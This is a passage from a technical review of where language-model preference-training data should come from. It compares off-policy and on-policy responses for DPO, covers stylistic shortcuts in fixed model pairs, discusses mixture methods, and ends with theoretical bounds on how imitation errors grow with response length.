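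Geng and colleagues also trained on all 21 pairs that seven Qwen 2.5 models can form. Results improved as the average delta grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then leveled off. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the trained model's own, better ones made little difference. This is hard to reconcile with the large gains Pan and colleagues saw from better chosen responses. Part of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measured results, because Pan and colleagues' large gains are mostly on AlpacaEval and Geng and colleagues average over many tests. Pan and colleagues' table also gives the delta view some support, since even low-over-worst pairs from UltraFeedback doubled the baseline win rate.

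Pairing responses from Qwen 72B with responses from the 32B or 14B model left the trained model worse than before, and the probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both responses are much better than the model's own, lowering the probability of the rejected one suppresses good behavior. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that pairs from a 7B and a 3B search model also lowered a stronger model's score on a question-answering test, by 1.3 points.

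### Why SFT fails on the same responses

Pan and colleagues' formula explains most of this, although they draw a different conclusion from it. Suppose the model being trained answers a question correctly 70% of the time, the model that writes the chosen responses 60%, and the model that writes the rejected responses 40%.

SFT trains the model to reproduce the chosen responses, so with enough training it would be right only 60% of the time, as they are. DPO with $\beta=1$ instead multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the ratio of that answer's frequency among the chosen responses to its frequency among the rejected ones. This ratio is 1.5 for right answers and 0.67 for wrong ones, which gives weights of $0.7\times1.5=1.05$ and $0.3\times0.67=0.20$. After rescaling, the model is right 84% of the time, up from 70% and better than either source. Reversing the labels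 would lower its accuracy to 51%.

The quality of the chosen responses therefore limits the policy's quality only in special cases, such as when the reference model writes the rejected responses and $\beta$ is 1. If the rejected responses come from a worse source, the policy can be better than the chosen responses.

Real models make many kinds of errors, and the two sources may differ in ways that have nothing to do with correctness. Geng and colleagues study when the useful part wins out, using logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and it is more accurate the closer it points to the true direction. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the true direction and the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. If training stops in time, the student improves with high probability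 when

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,s$$

Here $s$ measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. If the student is at 0.8 and the teachers are at 0.6 and 0.5, the left side is 0.036, and $s$ has to stay below 0.045. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so $s$ is usually tiny. Language models that learned from much the same text may well share errors, which would make the condition harder to meet.

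Experiments on larger models show the same contrast between SFT and DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a 7B reasoning model that started at an average of 70.3. More SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO with those responses as preferred and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected raised it to 72.9. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that SFT on a weak 7B model's reasoning hurt an 8B reasoning model, but DPO with the same responses as preferred and a 3B model's as rejected helped about as much as DPO on verified responses from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

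The Olmo result doesn't quite fit the simple account. Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2, so copying it perfectly would have improved Olmo a lot. Olmo's developers conjecture that the responses were weaker than the data the model had already learned from. Another possible explanation is that a 7B model can't match a 32B model and can't recover from its own mistakes. But the earlier SFT data also came from other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, so outside authorship alone can't explain why this round failed.

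Another result from Lee and colleagues makes it less clear what the delta consists of. They sorted one model's mathematics answers by correctness and trained on all four combinations of right and wrong answers as the preferred and rejected response. Every combination improved the trained model's score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when wrong answers were preferred to right ones. They infer that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. The gains are small, so some general effect of DPO training could also explain part of them.

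### When two models write everything

The formula applies equally to useful and useless differences. If the chosen model puts its answers in bold 90% of the time and the rejected model does so 10% of the time, then with $\beta=1$ the target for a policy that used bold half the time would be about 99%. In the example above, correctness rose only from 70% to 84%.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, study this problem. Take any stylistic feature, such as a bulleted list, and let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be how often the chosen and rejected models use it. They ask how often someone who sees only this feature could guess which response is labeled chosen. If just one response has the feature, the guess follows it, and otherwise it is a coin toss. For two fixed models that write independently, the accuracy is

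$$\text{Acc}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullets in 90% of its responses and the smaller one in 20%, bullets alone predict the label 85% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't change this. The problem can also exist when the models' averages match. One model might use more bullets than the other in mathematics and fewer in code, so that both use them about equally often overall. The trained model can still distinguish mathematics from code and learn a separate shortcut for each.

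With a pool of models, the model that uses more bullets wins some comparisons and loses others. The accuracy of favoring bullets then depends on the average difference, and it falls to 50% if bullets are unrelated to quality. If better models use more bullets, pooling doesn't remove this shortcut.

To test this, Curci and colleagues took the preference mix for OLMo2-1B, in which several models wrote the responses and a judge ranked them. They kept the prompts but replaced all the responses with ones from fixed pairs of models, always labeling the larger model's response as chosen. Before preference training, OLMo2-1B-SFT averaged 38.75% on four benchmarks.

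| Source of the responses | Change in average (points) |
|---|---|
| Original mix, many models and a judge | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 |
| OLMo2 32B over 1B | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −0.53 |
| OLMo2 7B over 1B | −0.88 |
| Average of the five pairs | −0.14 |

They also trained six other models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Aya families. The original mix improved all six models' average scores, by 0.52 to 3.83 points. When the training pairs instead used Qwen3 4B responses as chosen and Qwen3 0.6B responses as rejected, three models improved by less and the other three got worse.

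Models trained on fixed pairs were about 27% more accurate at telling chosen from rejected responses than with the original mix, but this gain didn't carry over to the benchmarks. On GSM8K prompts, a simple classifier using only 11 formatting features could separate chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly for one pair of models and fairly well for another. Length was an obvious clue in the Qwen and Gemma pairs, where the chosen response was longer more than 80% of the time. The OLMo2 pairs did no better, even though length wasn't an obvious clue in them.

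The original mix had both more writers and a judge, so the comparison changed two things at once. Curci and colleagues partly separated the two effects by drawing responses from nine models and ranking the models by benchmark scores, with no judge for individual responses. Compared with the average fixed pair, this raised the gain from 0.55 to 1.45 points for one trained model, from 0.82 to 2.00 for another and from 0.15 to 0.54 for a third, but a fourth didn't benefit. All four still did worse than with the judged mix, so diversity probably accounts for only part of the difference. The researchers didn't remove the stylistic clues directly, which would have been a stronger test of the cause.

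None of this contradicts Geng and colleagues' result outright. Curci and colleagues used different prompts, mostly trained smaller or older models, and didn't test Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, the pair that had worked best. But their results show that a difference in average quality isn't enough to make a pair of models useful.

The study criticizes the way developers pair their sources. It doesn't by itself show compounding error, because a model can learn a stylistic shortcut even if one mistake doesn't lead to more. OLMo2-1B-SFT did slightly worse with the OLMo2 pairs than with the Qwen3 pairs, even though a closely related model wrote the rejected responses in the OLMo2 pairs. Those pairs should have worked best if distance from the trained model were the main problem. The original mix also helped models from other families, for which it was mostly or entirely off-policy. A shortcut can also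 arise when the trained model writes one side of every pair, and Wang and colleagues found that pairing a model's own responses with a stronger model's can make the trained model less safe.

### What open developers found

Few developers publish comparisons of response sources. *Tulu 3* compared three sets of responses to the same prompts. In the first, other models wrote all the responses. In the second, called "strictly on-policy," each pair had one response from the SFT model and one from another model, so only half the responses were on-policy. The third combined the first two so that each model contributed equally. Including the SFT model's responses gave a better average than the fully off-policy set, which favors using some on-policy data.

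The same developers also found evidence that response quality matters. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and other existing datasets, had their newer pool of models write new responses, and had GPT-4o label them. The new versions worked better than the originals. Their final mix also beat UltraFeedback by more for the 70B model (3.3 points) than for the 8B model (1.8). They suggest the reason is that most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models less capable than their 70B model. Their final data for the 8B model was mostly off-policy, so they evidently saw on-policy responses as a useful addition to off-policy data.

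The Olmo 3 developers used a fixed pair of models to produce preference data for their reasoning model, partly because few open reasoning models were available to form a pool. For the non-reasoning version, they had more models to choose from and added judged pairs of responses from a varied pool to the fixed-pair data. The combination worked better than either alone. This fits Curci and colleagues' finding that variety helps and Geng and colleagues' claim that unjudged pairs contain a usable signal.

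Olmo's developers followed the reasoning model's off-policy DPO with reinforcement learning on the model's own responses, which raised the 7B model's average from 72.7 to 74.1 in a single run. Reinforcement learning without the DPO stage gave 71.9. IFEval fell from 77.9 to 75.9 after DPO, then rose to 82.3 after reinforcement learning. The final model's scores can't rule out that DPO on other models' responses left the model bad at recovering from its own mistakes, because the later training could have repaired some of the damage.

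## The case that the best source depends on the model and the task

Two studies ran DPO on preference data from different sources and compared the results. Sun and colleagues found that the better source differed between models and, for one model, changed between rounds of training. Li and Khashabi found that it changed with the type of prompt. Neither the imitation argument for using a model's own responses nor the quality argument for using the best available ones, whoever wrote them, makes the choice depend on the model or the task.

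### Two rounds of DPO in four orders

Sun and colleagues chose models at different stages of training. Meta had already put Llama-3-8B-Instruct through SFT and RLHF. The SFT version of Zephyr-7B had been fine-tuned only on example chats. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, had undergone neither SFT nor RLHF, so the researchers first gave it one pass of SFT on the same chats.

Each model then went through two rounds of DPO. An off-policy round used response pairs from UltraFeedback, while an on-policy round used two responses that the model itself generated for each UltraFeedback prompt just before the round began. PairRM labeled every pair. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates in percent.

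| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

After one round, Llama-3 had gained about three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback, while Zephyr had gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback as from its own. If each of the 805 comparisons were a plain win or loss, these scores would have standard errors of 1.2 to 1.7 points, so the two models' gaps of 6 and 7 points are unlikely to come from the choice of test prompts. Phi-2's differences are under 2 points and could be noise.

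In the second round, Zephyr gained more from its own responses, but only if the first round had used UltraFeedback. In that case, its own responses added 12.5 points, while a second round on UltraFeedback added only 3.0. If Zephyr had started with its own responses, UltraFeedback still added more (8.5 points against 5.5). Training on UltraFeedback and then on its own responses took Zephyr to 33.3%, while the opposite order took it to 22.2%. The better order, with outside data first, resembles DAgger's.

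The second round puts off-policy data at a disadvantage, though. UltraFeedback is a fixed set of pairs, so the second off-policy round trains on the same responses as the first, while each on-policy round uses new ones. This repetition could partly explain why UltraFeedback added so little in the second round. Using new responses from the same outside models would have tested this.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between the data and the policy isn't the only factor in preference training, and perhaps not the main one. Their results support this conclusion for DPO but don't contradict the imitation argument, because PairRM can't supply the right answer as a DAgger expert would. If a weak model wrote both responses and both are bad, the model being trained learns which is less bad and may never train on a good one.

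### Injection and fine-tuning

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that preference training has two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model rarely writes anything the judge would rate highly, so it needs varied responses that show what the judge prefers. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, the model can generate good responses by itself, and high-quality data helps more than variety. On this account, Llama-3 was in the fine-tuning stage from the start, Phi-2 never left the injection stage, and Zephyr moved from the first stage to the second by training on UltraFeedback.

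To test the idea, they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then trained Zephyr on them. The responses are off-policy for Zephyr but, like on-policy responses, all come from a single model.

| Data for Zephyr | Gain from the SFT model | Gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3's responses | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr's own responses | 5.6 | 12.5 |

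A randomly picked Llama-3 response beat UltraFeedback's *chosen* response 58.8% of the time, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo with a correction for length. Yet Llama-3's responses improved the untrained Zephyr less than half as much as UltraFeedback did. This counts against the view that the quality of the chosen response matters most. It also means UltraFeedback didn't help Zephyr simply by coming from other models, because Llama-3's responses also came from another model.

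In the second round, Zephyr's own responses beat Llama-3's by 4 points, even though Llama-3 had the higher AlpacaEval score at that point (24.6% against 20.8%). This apparent benefit of authorship comes entirely from the length correction, since the two versions of Zephyr scored 36.9% and 37.0% before it was applied.

The evidence that variety helped in the first round is weaker than it looks, because Sun and colleagues' measure of diversity is closer to contrast within a pair than to variety across a dataset. They measure the difference between the log-probabilities that the model being trained gives to the chosen and the rejected response. This difference fluctuated widely for UltraFeedback and stayed near zero for the other two datasets. But two responses with equal log-probabilities can have completely different content, and a longer response usually has a lower log-probability regardless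 of its content.

UltraFeedback's pairs probably also differ more in quality than Llama-3's. Sun and colleagues used a version that pairs the best of four models' responses with one of the others, and PairRM then relabels the pair. Each Llama-3 pair is two samples from one model. The quality gap, which Geng and colleagues call the delta, might therefore explain Zephyr's first round as well as diversity does.

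### Measuring the boundary

Sun and colleagues also give a procedure for deciding which stage a model is in before training it:

1. Take a set of prompts (they used 2,000), each with two stored responses from outside models.
2. Have the current policy write two responses to each prompt.
3. Have the preference model compare each of the policy's responses with each outside response, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
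4. Compute the share of comparisons that the policy's responses win. If this boundary score is above 0.5, train on the policy's own responses, and otherwise on the outside ones.

One caption in the paper describes the score as the outside responses' share, but the algorithm and the results only make sense if it is the policy's share. The SFT version of Zephyr scored 0.40, so it won about 3,200 of 8,000 comparisons. The procedure takes about 3% as much computation as one pass of DPO.

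The justification starts from an ideal distribution over responses, $\pi_G$, that reproduces the judge's preferences:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Sun and colleagues argue that the best training data comes from whichever source is closer to $\pi_G$, measuring closeness by how often the source and the judge rank two responses in the same order. They assume that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than it gives the other source's. Under that assumption, the policy agrees with the judge exactly when the judge prefers the policy's response, so its rate of agreement equals its win rate.

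The assumption held in 84% to 97% of comparisons for the policies that were checked. Nobody can check it for the outside pool, because the pool is a mix of models whose combined probabilities are unknown. Agreement on order is also a loose measure of closeness, since a distribution that gives two responses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 ranks them the same way as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The derivation makes the score reasonable but doesn't guarantee that it picks the better data.

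### Do the stages predict anything?

The stages alone are only labels, because Sun and colleagues first assigned each model to a stage according to which data had worked better for it. The boundary score can make real predictions, since it needs no training results. They computed it for five models, adding Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B to the original three:

| Model | At the start | After an off-policy round | After an on-policy round |
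|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The score correctly predicted the better source for the next round in 14 of these 15 cases. This is limited evidence, because the 15 checkpoints come from only five models and some of the differences between sources are a fraction of a point. The crude rule of using on-policy data for Llama-3 and off-policy data for every other model is also right in 14 cases.

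A checkpoint's own AlpacaEval win rate is an even better guide to which source wins. On-policy data won for every checkpoint that started above 20% and lost for every one that started below 14%. Such a cutoff is easy to find after seeing the results, but it suggests a simpler explanation than two stages, which is that a model gains more from its own responses once they are good enough. The boundary score measures much the same thing, since it compares the quality of two sources according to PairRM. It has no term for diversity, although the injection stage is supposed to require diversity. Sun and colleagues also point out that the same checkpoint can be in either stage, depending on the outside dataset and the judge.

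The score's recommendation was wrong only for Zephyr after an on-policy round. The score of 0.58 favored more on-policy data, but UltraFeedback helped more. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of comparisons in a second test. The recommendation reversed because that test used GPT-4 Turbo with a length correction as the judge instead of PairRM and compared Zephyr's responses only with UltraFeedback's chosen ones.

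A repeat of the experiment on the original three models used SLiC-HF, an older preference method that trains the model to keep the chosen response's log-probability above the rejected one's by a set margin. The score was right in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, Llama-3 had reached 28.9% after an off-policy round, and the score of 0.66 favored on-policy data for the next one, but training on that data lowered the result to 12.7%. The same sequence worked well with DPO, so the failure seems to come from an interaction between the method and the data, which can't be detected by comparing response quality.

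### Math and coding against open-ended prompts

Li and Khashabi looked for differences between tasks. They had noticed that in earlier work, including Tang and colleagues' study, on-policy methods had only a small advantage on general chat, and that another comparison had found the largest gains on grade-school math. They therefore expected on-policy data to help mostly on tasks with right or wrong answers and to make little difference on open-ended prompts.

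They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on UltraFeedback prompts. The off-policy pairs held the stored responses, and the on-policy pairs held responses from the starting checkpoint. A reward model with 27 billion parameters labeled both sets. They then sorted the AlpacaEval prompts by type and compared the length-controlled win rates in four categories. For Llama-3.1, the results were:

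| Category | On-policy minus off-policy (points) |
|---|---|
| Math | +5.7 |
| Coding | +7.0 |
| Creative writing | −2.9 |
| Recommendations | −3.3 |

The math and coding results match the prediction. On open-ended prompts, the predicted difference was almost zero, so the off-policy lead there is a new finding and should be treated with more caution. The on-policy advantage also didn't grow with response length.

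All four categories are small. Li and Khashabi had GPT-4o-mini sort AlpacaEval's 805 prompts into 16 types. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) sorts the same prompts into different categories and counts 52 on mathematics and logic, 44 on software and coding, and 39 on literature and writing. If Li and Khashabi's categories are about that size, the leads in math and coding each amount to about three prompts, and the deficit in creative writing to about one. A win rate near 27% on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 6 points, which is about as large as the biggest of these gaps.

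The judge is also a problem, because AlpacaEval measures GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, not whether a mathematical answer is correct. Li and Khashabi ran eight other benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge and instruction-following, but none is a dedicated test of math or code. Their claim about objective tasks therefore rests on GPT-4 Turbo's preferences on perhaps a hundred prompts.

### An equal mixture

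The result with more support is that a mixture of the two sources beats either one alone. Li and Khashabi's method, SIMPLEMIX, draws responses from the starting checkpoint and from the outside dataset with equal probability and then runs ordinary DPO on the same total number of pairs. They also tried it on HelpSteer2, a dataset whose responses come mostly from Nvidia's Nemotron models and Mixtral, with some by human writers. These are length-controlled win rates on the whole of AlpacaEval, in percent:

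| Training data | Tülu 3, UltraFeedback | Tülu 3, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 8.5 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Off-policy | 14.2 | 14.7 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| On-policy | 15.2 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| Equal mixture | 20.6 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 29.1 |

Scores for on-policy and off-policy data differ by less than a point in every column, while the mixture beats the better of the two by 1.5 to 5.9 points. The mixture also beat the better single source each time on the average of the other eight benchmarks, by 0.4 to 1.1 points. Li and Khashabi report an average improvement of 6.03 points on AlpacaEval, but that figure matches the Tülu 3 columns alone. The average is about 4.5 points over both models and 3.0 for Llama-3.1. When they varied the proportions on UltraFeedback, an even split worked best for both models.

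Two earlier papers had similar findings. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) also got its best results by combining the two sources, and *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) got better results than with either source by using a method that balances response quality against distance from the policy.

It is less clear why the mixture works. One possibility is that UltraFeedback's responses, which come from 17 models, add variety that the model's own samples lack. Li and Khashabi tried to get variety from Llama-3.1 itself by sampling at higher temperatures (which makes unlikely tokens more likely) or by asking for a response unlike the earlier ones. Higher temperatures lowered the win rate slightly, from 26.9% to 26.2%, and asking for different responses lowered it to 21.4%, below the model's score before training.

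They conclude that variety doesn't help if it comes from worse responses. But the responses in the mixture had a much higher average reward than even Llama-3.1's ordinary samples (−3.4 against −9.4). The mixture could therefore have done better because of quality alone, and the experiment doesn't rule out that variety helps when quality stays the same.

In a test more relevant to the mismatch, Li and Khashabi trained Llama-3.1 on subsets of UltraFeedback, choosing pairs by total reward, by the reward gap, by how dissimilar the two responses were, or by how probable the starting model found them. Selecting by reward worked better than selecting by probability for every subset size except the largest, which was half of the data. If unfamiliar prefixes were the main problem, the most probable responses should have worked best. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to familiar text, because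 they measured probability by summing log-probabilities over tokens, which favors short responses. Keeping only the best 40% of UltraFeedback by reward also improved the mixture.

### Two similar models, two answers

The two studies disagree about models that should behave alike. With UltraFeedback prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did 6.3 points better with its own responses in Sun and colleagues' study, while its close successor, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did 0.6 points worse with its own in Li and Khashabi's. Tülu 3 started at 8.5%, about where Zephyr did, so it should have gained far more from outside responses, but it gained slightly less.

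The apparent difference between models may partly come from how far each policy moved from its reference model and which labeling model's preferences it learned. Sun and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 and Li and Khashabi set it to 0.1, so the policies in the first study could move much further. The first study also used a labeling model with 0.4 billion parameters, while the second used one with 27 billion. Neither group reports how the comparison between sources changes with $\beta$ or the labeling model, and Li and Khashabi warn that their conclusions may not hold for other settings.

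A model's win rate can also rise as it picks up habits that a user wouldn't want. Sun and colleagues show Zephyr's answers to a request for one word to complete "She was wearing a ____ dress". Before preference training, Zephyr answered "Red". After a round on UltraFeedback and a round on its own responses, the sequence that gave its highest score, it listed ten kinds of dress with a sentence about each. They chose this single example because it was short, but Zephyr's average response had also become three times as long.

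The two studies compare win rates for models that date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters. UltraFeedback is equally old, and the best models that contributed responses to it, such as the original GPT-4, are far behind current ones. By Sun and colleagues' measure, a strong model today would win most comparisons with those responses and should train on its own responses instead. A newer set of responses from other models could change that result, since the measure depends on the quality of both sources.

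## Whether errors must grow with response length

The disagreement over data sources is partly theoretical. Under the classical bound for imitation, the error from copying someone else's behavior can grow with the square of a task's length. If that growth were unavoidable for language models, training on other models' responses would get steadily worse as responses got longer, however good those responses were. Newer results show that a model can avoid this growth if it can represent its source, though the growth may still occur otherwise.

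### When the model can match its source

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reanalyzed plain cloning with log loss, the loss that SFT uses. Minimizing it also maximizes the probability of the stored sequences as wholes. They measure the remaining error with the squared Hellinger distance between the source's distribution $P$ over whole sequences and the learner's distribution $Q$:

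$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_{y}\Big(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)}\Big)^2$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 2 if they have no sequence in common. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite class $\Pi$ of policies that includes the source, and trains on $N$ stored sequences. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

The length of the sequences doesn't appear. If the source is also deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, a small distance guarantees a small loss of reward. Let $V$ be the expected total reward, and suppose the total always lies between 0 and $R$. Then

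$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\le\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

With a million policies, 10,000 sequences and $\delta=0.01$, the learner loses at most 1.5% of $R$, whether the sequences have 100 steps or 10,000.

The guarantee requires a policy class that contains the source and a normalized reward, so that $R$ stays fixed as sequences get longer. A single grade for a whole response meets the reward condition. If the reward instead counts correct tokens, $R$ equals the length $T$, and the bound grows linearly with $T$. The steps must also share parameters, as they do in a transformer, which uses the same weights at every position. If each step had its own policy, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with $T$, and a reward for each token would then make the bound quadratic again.

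The proof counts runs that contain any disagreement with the expert, rather than wrong steps. The learner and a deterministic expert reach the same states until they first disagree, so the probability that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. A run with a disagreement can lose at most $R$, so the expected loss is at most $R$ times that probability.

In the CLIFF example, the classical bound gave 10 wrong steps out of 100. Foster and colleagues would get the same number by multiplying the 10% of runs with a disagreement by $R=100$. The classical analysis fixes the error rate per step, so longer runs contain more errors. Foster and colleagues instead limit the share of runs with any error, and with log loss and a class that contains the source, that limit depends on the amount of data and the complexity of the class.

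This argument needs a model that writes from left to right, since such a model never leaves the source's prefixes if it matches the source at all of them. (For diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several passes, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models*, prove that a student can match its training targets perfectly and still generate almost entirely wrong text.)

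Language models sample their responses, so the guarantee for a source that samples is more relevant than the one for a deterministic source. It still doesn't depend on length if the reward is normalized, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data. In the example above, the learner could lose up to 6% of $R$, and halving that would take four times as many sequences. With a reward for each token, the number of sequences needed can again grow with the square of the length, even if the learner has access to the expert during training.

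The bound is more useful for showing how the loss scales than for estimating its size. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each could in principle be any of $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ policies. With that count, the deterministic bound guarantees nothing until $N$ reaches about 700 billion responses. Trained networks generalize far better than such counts suggest, so the bound doesn't explain their performance.

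Foster and colleagues also prove that, under their conditions, no interactive method such as DAgger can improve on offline training for every policy class, even when the expert can easily repair any mistake. Interaction can still help with particular problems. In a two-step task they construct, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but the second step offers an easy correction. An offline learner has to learn the rule, while an online learner can skip it and learn only the correction. The orbits example also had only two steps, so seeing one's own mistakes can evidently be useful for reasons unrelated to length.

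The experiments support the theory only in part. Imitators of a simulated walking robot and of an Atari player lost about the same share of reward at every length from 50 to 500 steps, and the Atari imitator did slightly better in longer games. But in the one language-like test, a small transformer learned to close nested brackets from another transformer with the same architecture. With a fixed number of examples, it failed more often on longer sequences.

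Foster and colleagues explain that longer bracket sequences need a more complex policy, and a rough measure of complexity based on the expert's weights rose with length. The explanation is plausible, but this measure tests it only indirectly. A long proof or program probably also needs a more complex policy than a short answer does, so a guarantee that assumes fixed complexity may not apply well to it.

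### When the model cannot match its source

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors can grow with response length $T$ when no policy in the class exactly matches the source. If the best policy in the class is at squared Hellinger distance $d$ from the source, next-token training can end at a policy whose squared distance is of order $dT$ (up to a constant limit), even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

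This can happen because log loss adds a penalty for every improbable token, which makes a rare failure expensive in long responses. Suppose 99.9% of prompts are in English and 0.1% in Welsh, and a small model has room for only one of two policies:

- The weak-Welsh policy matches the source exactly in English. In Welsh, it gives each of the source's tokens a tenth of the right probability, so nearly all its Welsh answers go wrong.
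- The weak-English policy matches the source exactly in Welsh. In English, it opens half its answers with a false statement that the source never makes, and otherwise matches the source.

The weak-English policy has an average extra log loss of $0.999\times\log 2=0.69$ at any length, because only the first token of an English answer is improbable. The weak-Welsh policy's extra loss is $0.001\times T\times\log 10$, which grows with the response length $T$.

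| Tokens per response | Extra loss, weak Welsh | Extra loss, weak English | Policy that training selects | Share of answers that go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.69 | Weak Welsh | 0.1% |
| 200 | 0.46 | 0.69 | Weak Welsh | 0.1% |
| 400 | 0.92 | 0.69 | Weak English | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.69 | Weak English | 50% |

The good policy remains available at every length, but training no longer selects it beyond about 300 tokens. A real model could settle on a policy in between, so the change would be less abrupt.

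Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that the factor grows at most roughly in proportion to $T$ if no policy gives the source's tokens extremely low probabilities. Every method whose loss is a sum of per-token terms has a factor of order $T$ in the worst case, even the forerunner of DAgger that trains a separate policy for each step with the expert's help. But the worst case in their proof has no shared parameters and a best possible error of only $2^{-T}$. At 300 tokens that is about $10^{-90}$, which is still negligible when multiplied by 300. They leave open whether a more realistic example exists that covers all such methods. For ordinary log loss, the best possible error needn't be tiny, as the Welsh example shows.

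Offline data contain enough information to keep errors from growing with response length. The $\rho$-estimator, a statistical method, compares policies by the probabilities they give to whole sequences. It uses the same stored sequences and keeps the error factor constant as length increases, but it requires a nested optimization that is impractical for large models. Still, a different loss on the old data might have helped, so a developer who sees errors grow with length can't conclude that the model needed its own samples. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether other interactive methods can avoid the growth.

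They say that a weaker student distilled from a powerful teacher may be unable to match it. A large model's next word can depend on a fact that the small model has no room to store, or on a calculation that it can't do before writing the word. UltraFeedback probably makes an exact match even harder, because its responses come from a mixture of 17 models.

But the theorem is most informative when $d$ is small, and it probably isn't small when a small model copies GPT-4. Suppose the two models' next-token distributions are at a squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 at every prefix. Over 300 tokens, the squared distance reaches 1.56 out of a possible 2, so it can't grow by a further factor of 300. Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that this measure of mismatch suits language-model pre-training.

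### The same policy under another distance

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, seem to find that errors need not grow with response length. They measure error with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions over whole sequences, which is the learner's average extra log loss compared with the source. By this measure, the error from next-token training is within a constant factor of the error of the best policy in the class, apart from an added error due to limited data. The factor is the same at any length.

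The constant factor comes from a property of KL divergence, which splits exactly into per-token terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P^{\pi})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim P^*}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is a prefix written by the source. Next-token training minimizes this sum, so it directly optimizes for the policy that is best in KL. Squared Hellinger distance has no exact rule of this kind. The error due to limited data grows in proportion to length. Xu and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this growth in general, but more data reduces the error.

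Both results can hold because they compare the trained policy with different "best" policies. The extra losses in the Welsh example are KL divergences. At 1,000 tokens the weak-English policy has the lower KL divergence, so training selects the best available policy by that measure. In Hellinger distance, the weak-Welsh policy is the best, and the selected policy is nearly 300 times as far from the source as the weak-Welsh policy. Training selects the same policy whichever measure is used to evaluate it, and half of that policy's English answers are wrong.

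Xu and colleagues conclude that the factor that grows with response length is an artifact of the choice of distance. That is a fair account of the factor, but choosing another distance doesn't make long responses any better. For a reward between 0 and 1, they guarantee a loss of at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, and they note that even the best policy's divergence typically grows with length. If the divergence is 0.01 per token, it reaches 3 over 300 tokens. The bound is then 1.22, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1.

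### Where this leaves DPO

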